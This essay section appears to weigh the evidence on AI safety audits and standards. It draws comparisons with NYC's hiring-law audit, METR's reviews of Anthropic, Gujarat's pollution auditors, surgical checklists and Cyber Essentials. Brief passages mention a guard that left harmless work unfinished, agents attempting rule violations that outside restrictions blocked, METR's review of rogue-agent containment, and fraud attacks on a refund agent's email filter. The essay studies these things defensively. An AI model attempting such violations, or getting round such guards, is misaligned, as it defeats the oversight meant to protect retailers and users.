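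In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the comptroller's team found 17 potential violations where the city department responsible for enforcement had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists other failings, including inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little enforcement without a complaint, and inadequate review of the bias audits. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

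The 17 cases are only potential violations, but the gap is too large for differences in judgement alone to explain. A template could avoid the first problem by requiring every adopter to publish either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. An inspector could then check whether the statement is false.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic

Frontier developers have begun to let outsiders examine their internal work. METR, whose fill-in safety framework appeared earlier, spent eleven weeks in autumn 2026 studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased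 models but, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, so this was mostly an audit of records.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

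The team also compared what Anthropic had published with what it had written internally. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number but gave readers a different impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small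 staff survey with coarse questions.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where evidence was withheld but have to trust METR's account of it.

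An audit report can avoid heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies withheld no important evidence except where the report notes it. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since a competitor would learn more from how Anthropic speeds up its research than from how it contains its agents.

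The assurance levels describe only how much the auditor can verify. METR's access to staff and records resembled AAL-2, although it ran no tests on the unreleased models. A regulator who reads the redacted version has much weaker grounds for confidence than METR does, so a certificate should also state how much of the evidence readers can see.

Reviews can also lead to changes. In October 2026, OpenAI described how it had extended the monitoring of its internal AI systems after an outside review found gaps.

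### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

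In practice, the auditors often skipped the measurements. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

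With the state's pollution regulator, they ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't refuse.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
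- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at 75% to 100% of the limit. The repeat measurements put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

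Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

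Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The estimate depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the effect, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

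Because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat measurements alone would do little if auditors could still win customers by being known as lenient, and auditors who were simply paid more could still take bribes.

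Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 but didn't introduce it until 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the officials can choose who inspects whom (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*).

### Independence against skill and access

A template for refund agents could copy most of this. Suppose 1,000 retailers each pay €6,000 a year into a fund, each retailer's audit costs €5,000, and a second auditor repeats 200 of the audits at €4,000 each. The repeats add €800 per retailer, bringing the total to €5,800, which the fund covers. The second auditor would need the same version of the agent, which is another reason to fix the version at the start.

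But the repeats would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat. Two trained people who measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar results. If one auditor breaks into the agent and the other doesn't, the second may be less skilled, and a bonus for agreement would encourage auditors to avoid difficult attacks. Any bonus would be better based on checks with a definite answer, such as whether the account can edit an address.

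Frontier developers are a harder case because very few people can audit them. Random assignment would often pick someone who doesn't understand the system and is therefore easy to mislead, even if independent. Anthropic is trying to widen access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and listed expertise and independence, including holding no shares in the company, among the things evaluators need. But Anthropic chose the evaluator and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

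METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't have the Gujarat auditors' financial reason to please a client. It still depends on companies for access and could lose it after a harsh report. Nothing in the published reviews suggests that this has softened METR's conclusions, and in two of them METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning. A template for this kind of audit should still protect the auditor by fixing the length of access and the rules for redaction before anyone knows the findings. Where a company withholds evidence from the public, a second evaluator could read the full version and publish whether it agrees, which would need only a few more experts.

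## Whether standard safeguards and audits reduce harm

An audit can show that the retailer follows its template. It can't show that retailers that follow the template suffer less fraud or leak fewer addresses than they otherwise would. Take the filter that screens the refund agent's email. Four findings about it are easy to confuse:

| Finding | Evidence that would show it | What could still be wrong |
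| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter works in a test | It stops 95% of the test attacks | Real attacks may differ |
| Retailers adopt it | Auditors find it running at 900 of 1,000 retailers | Clerks may release every email it holds |
| Incidents fall | Successful frauds drop from 200 a year to 100 | Fraudsters may have moved to other targets |
| The filter caused the fall | Frauds drop more at retailers that received the filter by lottery | The effect may fade as attackers adapt |

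Nobody seems to have published a controlled field study comparing real incidents with and without a standard AI safeguard. There is plenty of evidence on how safeguards perform in tests, some on their adoption, and very little on whether they reduce harm.

### The evidence for AI

Safeguards can sharply reduce incidents in tests. *AIR* (2026) presents a system that responds to incidents by writing rules to block similar plans. Over three rounds of risky tasks, incidents fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2 for an embodied agent, one that controls a physical or simulated body. But the later tasks resembled the earlier ones, whereas a fraudster would switch to a plan that no rule covers. Incident counts also leave out a guard's side effects. In 55 of 300 test runs of *AgentGuard* (2026), a guard for coding agents, the agent left harmless work unfinished.

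Most writing on safeguards doesn't test them. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) reviews sources on programming by prompting an AI and finds 272 discussions of a safeguard. Of these, 149 only recommend the safeguard, 85 describe it in use, and 38 evaluate it, with mixed results. Thirty of the 38 evaluations came from outside the academic literature, many of them in reports about a tool or system.

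According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence on how well risk management works in the real world "remains limited", partly because few organisations report incidents. The report also says it is too early to tell whether recent laws, such as California's SB-53, affect harm. It cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

Collections of past failures can't show how much safeguards reduce harm. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) uses 52 publicly reported incidents, from March 2016 to January 2026, to argue for guards that act while an agent runs. The paper treats the incidents as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for every case. To estimate the guards' effect, one would also need to know how many systems failed despite having them and how many avoided failure without them.

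Incidents can increase even while a safeguard is working well. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and concludes that safety work is falling further behind deployment. The counts alone don't support that conclusion. If people used AI more than 2.4 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, incidents per use fell. The security firm CrowdStrike also saw an 89% yearly rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, which could also have raised the count.

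Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. They recommend estimating harm and use separately. If incidents with refund agents rise from 100 to 150 a year while the number of agents rises from 10,000 to 30,000, the yearly rate per agent halves from 1% to 0.5%. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating" and take it as a sign that safeguards are working. That goes a little too far, because the new agents might belong to small shops that fraudsters ignore, or the underlying models might have improved.

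One of the paper's examples shows that the number of incident reports can be a poor guide to the number of harmful events. It concerns conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm in a US user, or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. A few entries that summarise many cases, such as one that draws on an OpenAI statement about its users, probably account for nearly all of the increase in estimated conversations.

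Better data may take a while. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, categorise and report incidents inconsistently. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish them. SB-53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a few frontier developers. None of these laws would require the retailer to report a fraud against its refund agent.

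Insurers have a financial reason to find out which safeguards work, but they have published little. In a survey covered by Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*, one in five insurance respondents said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. That figure can't show whether clients with better safeguards had fewer losses.

### Surgical checklists

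Medicine has much better outcome data, and its experience with checklists should make template authors cautious. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population*, studied a 19-item World Health Organization list meant to improve communication and consistency in the operating theatre. They followed 3,733 patients before the list was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Thousands of hospitals adopted the idea.

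Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

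The checklist may still have helped. The odds of death were 9% lower after adoption, with a 95% interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months. But the interval excludes anything close to the drop at the eight hospitals, where the death rate nearly halved.

One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010. Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, thought this unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the list compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. Urbach and colleagues suspect that this comparison is misleading, because staff may skip the list in emergencies,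 for example, when patients are more likely to die anyway. Incomplete lists also can't fully explain Ontario's results, because the eight hospitals improved without completing every item either, as Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* points out.

Perhaps, then, the benefit comes from surgical teams working together differently, and the checklist is only a convenient way to start that change. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of programme when they introduced the checklist.

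The original study may also have overestimated the effect. It had no control group, and the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching, which often makes people work more carefully. Hospitals that improve are more likely to publish. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adoption and three had significantly more. If only those six had published, the policy would have looked effective despite having no clear effect across the province.

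Ontario's patients may have had less to gain. Their initial complication rate was about a third of that in the eight hospitals, and 61% of the procedures were day surgery. The two studies also measured complications differently, since Haynes and colleagues collected their own data and Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which they concede may have hidden some changes. In a commentary published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions. They know the programme well but have an interest in its success.

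We can't tell from the two studies which explanation is right, because both compare the same hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced. Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that nobody had yet shown the checklist to work in a randomised trial, although such a trial was feasible.

### Random inspections in California

Regulators tend to inspect workplaces where they expect trouble, so inspected firms may have more injuries than others even if inspections help. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that adjusting statistically for such differences can still give highly inaccurate results. California's workplace safety agency, however, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection.

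Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

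The agency picked the inspected firms by lottery, but the study isn't quite a randomised trial because the researchers didn't know which uninspected firms had been in the lottery. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, therefore rates its causal evidence as moderate. According to the review, the comparison is more credible because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections. The data came from compensation claims, so a firm that discouraged its workers from claiming would also look safer.

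Even so, this is decent evidence that outside inspections can reduce harm as well as improve paperwork. It is consistent with the Gujarat experiment, in which plants polluted less once their auditors had an incentive to report honestly. In both places, a regulator could act on the findings, so an audit that only the retailer reads might reduce harm much less.

### Who chooses Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is the closest existing scheme to a safety template for ordinary businesses. The British government launched it in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. To get a certificate, an organisation must have five protections: firewalls, secure settings, controls on user accounts, defences against malware, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, the organisation assesses itself and a certifier verifies its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds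 independent testing.

The Cyber Essentials protections do well in technical studies. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* cites 2015 research where they dealt with 99% of 200 internet vulnerabilities, and a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms where they dealt fully with 69% of vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. But only about 31,000 organisations, fewer than 1% of those eligible, held a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

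In 2022 data, certified organisations also made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister gave a newer figure of 92% and said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security.

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones can't show whether certification reduces harm, because organisations choose whether to get certified. The scheme covers 31% of large private firms but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. In the evaluation's survey, the most common main reason for certifying, given by 35% of users, was that government contracts required it. A firm that wins government contracts probably differs from its competitors in many other ways that affect its security.

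Certified organisations could be 80% less likely to make a claim even if certification had no effect, provided that more of them were careful to begin with. In an invented example, 0.5% of careful organisations and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year. If 95% of certified organisations are careful, compared with 30% of the others, then 0.73% of certified organisations make a claim each year, compared with 3.65% of the rest. Careless organisations would have to claim ten times as often as careful ones to produce this gap, so some real benefit from certification seems likely, but the claims data can't show how large it is.

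The evaluation surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It didn't measure attacks, because they are rare and organisations under-report them. Among users, 82% were confident that the protections work against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators put down to overconfidence. Users also thought they would very likely have adopted the protections without the scheme, in which case the certificate itself changed little.

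*Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a large wealth management company that asked all of its more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification. Security incidents fell by about 80%. Asking every firm partly avoids the problem of self-selection, but the centre mentions no comparison group, so other changes during the same period may have contributed.

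### What carries over to AI

The evidence from other fields seems most relevant to ordinary mistakes, such as wrong refunds. Like workplace injuries, these are frequent, countable and unintentional, so independent inspections would plausibly reduce them, though not necessarily by 9.4%.

The doubts about Ontario apply more to safeguards that people carry out than to those built into code. A nurse can tick a box when the team hasn't spoken, and a clerk can release a held email without reading it, but the payment code can't skip its own check of the card. A template that relies on code for its main protections should therefore lose less of its effect between the trial and everyday use than a checklist does.

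Attackers are a bigger obstacle because, unlike a loose scaffold, they can adapt to an inspection. A fraudster can read a published template and look for what it omits. Cyber Essentials also faces attackers, and its designers claim only that it helps against common attacks that use readily available tools, not against advanced, targeted ones. A refund-agent template would probably have the same limits. It might stop most copied attacks but do much less against someone who spends a month targeting one retailer.

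AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. Levine and colleagues used data from 1996 to 2006 and published in 2012. A study of a particular email filter on that schedule would be out of date by the time it was published. It would be better to study features that should outlast several generations of models, such as separate payment code or random audits.

Almost none of this evidence applies to rare and severe harms. Haynes and colleagues could detect an effect with fewer than 8,000 patients because complications were common, affecting one in nine. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments. Even excellent results for refund agents wouldn't show that a frontier developer's safeguards against biological weapons work.

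### How a standard could add risk

Staff may try to pass the checklist rather than make the system safe. A retailer could tune its filter to the template's test emails and neglect the fraudulent emails it receives. Planted attacks would expose this if someone outside the company wrote them.

A certificate could also make managers complacent. A retailer might stop having staff review refunds above €150 because an auditor has approved the agent. The Cyber Essentials survey provides some evidence against this. Users rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held a certificate, although worried organisations may be more likely to seek certification. Of the 53 organisations in the survey certified to ISO 27001, a broader security standard, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the basic protections. A buyer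 who sees an impressive certificate may wrongly assume that the basics are in place, unless the certificate lists what the auditor didn't test.

Rules also go out of date, and an old rule does the most damage when it forbids a better design. Cyber Essentials reviews its protections every 12 months. An AI template would need to update its filters more often than that, and to allow a separate safety argument for unusual designs. Frequent updates burden small firms, which have to keep up with them.

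The most serious objection to standardising is that every adopter may share the same flaw. In the earlier example, a retailer had a 2% chance each year of an attack costing €2 million. Suppose there are 1,000 such retailers. If their weaknesses are independent, about 20 suffer an attack each year, rarely more than 30, and together they lose about €40 million. If they all share one weakness and attackers exploit it everywhere at once, they lose €2 billion in one year out of 50, on average, and nothing in the others. The average yearly loss is the same, but an insurer that could easily pay €40 million every year might not survive paying €2 billion at once.

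A template can therefore reduce average losses and still increase losses in the worst year. If it cut the chance of the shared attack to 0.5%, the average loss would fall to €10 million a year, but a year with an attack would still cost €2 billion. A safeguard can itself be the shared flaw, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

This risk would remain without a standard template, because many retailers already rent the same few models. A template could reduce it by requiring limits that hold when the model fails. With the daily payout limit of €300,000, the worst case falls from €2 billion to €300 million. The template's author could also permit several designs, release updates to a few retailers at a time, and warn every adopter after the first attack. Several designs cost more to test and maintain than one, so the case for variety is strongest where the shared part has to interpret language.

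### A study that could settle part of the question

A trial could test whether a template reduces serious incidents at retailers that use AI agents to handle refunds. Researchers would randomly assign half of the retailers to use the template, while the others kept their existing safeguards. The main outcome would be whether, within a year, a retailer had a serious incident such as a leaked address or more than €10,000 in fraudulent refunds.

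The number of retailers needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the yearly incident rate without the template and p₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size.

| Outcome | Without the template | With the template | Retailers per group |
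| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very rare disaster | 0.01% | 0.005% | About 470,000 |
| Serious incident, with a fall as small as California's | 1% | 0.906% | About 168,000 |
| Serious incident, halved | 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| Near-miss, halved | 10% | 5% | About 430 |

The trial would need about 9,400 retailers to detect a halving of serious incidents, and only about 70 of those retailers would have an incident. Levine and colleagues could detect a much smaller effect with 818 firms because they had several years of data and injuries are far more common.

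Retailers that share a vendor aren't independent, since one flaw could affect all of them. With 20 retailers per vendor and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the required number of retailers nearly doubles, to about 9,200 per group. The lottery should then assign whole vendors, so that no vendor has to run two versions or can carry improvements from one group to the other.

Incidents also need to be measured the same way in both groups. Retailers with the template would keep better logs and might discover more of their incidents, which would make the template look worse than it is. Outside investigators could avoid this by examining the same number of randomly chosen refunds at every retailer. Fraudsters could bias the result in the other direction by moving from protected retailers to unprotected ones. The trial would then show a benefit even if total fraud stayed the same. Assigning the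 template to whole countries or types of shop would reduce this problem but require an even larger trial.

The same trial could test audits by assigning random inspections to half of each group. This would show whether a template works without anyone checking it, and would need only a moderately larger sample unless audits greatly change the template's effect. The researchers should publish their outcome measure and analysis plan before the trial. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that machine-learning conferences don't require this, although many journals do for field experiments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives AI researchers some guidance on running trials, but concentrates on how AI affects human performance.

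Staggered adoption would be cheaper. An insurer that already plans to require the template from 1,200 clients can introduce it to 100 a month in random order. Each month, researchers compare clients that have the template with those still waiting. A new model or a wave of fraud affects both groups, so it is less likely to distort the comparison. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists this design, usually called the stepped wedge, among those for randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions. Ontario's hospitals adopted their checklists at different times between June 2008 and September 2010. If the province had randomised the order, it could have learned much more at little extra cost.

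Even with a staggered rollout, serious incidents would be too rare for a useful comparison. At a yearly rate of 1%, only about a dozen of the 1,200 clients would have one during the rollout. The insurer would also have to count near-misses, such as when the code blocks a payment to the wrong card.

Near-misses can reveal danger that harm figures don't show. In one test in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a model's rate of attempted violations was 82%, but its rate of actual violations was 41% because outside restrictions blocked the rest. However, a retailer that adds guards will record more blocked attempts, so a rise in near-misses could mean more danger or better detection. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to record attempts the same way in both groups they compare, before any guard acts.

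Planted attacks avoid much of this difficulty because the researchers know how many they sent. Suppose 10% of them succeed without the template and 5% with it. If each retailer receives ten attacks and the correlation between results at the same retailer is 0.1, about 82 retailers per group would be enough to detect the difference. Such a trial wouldn't show how real fraudsters respond to the template, but an insurer could finish it within months. If the template made no difference even to planted attacks, there would be little reason to recruit 9,400 retailers.
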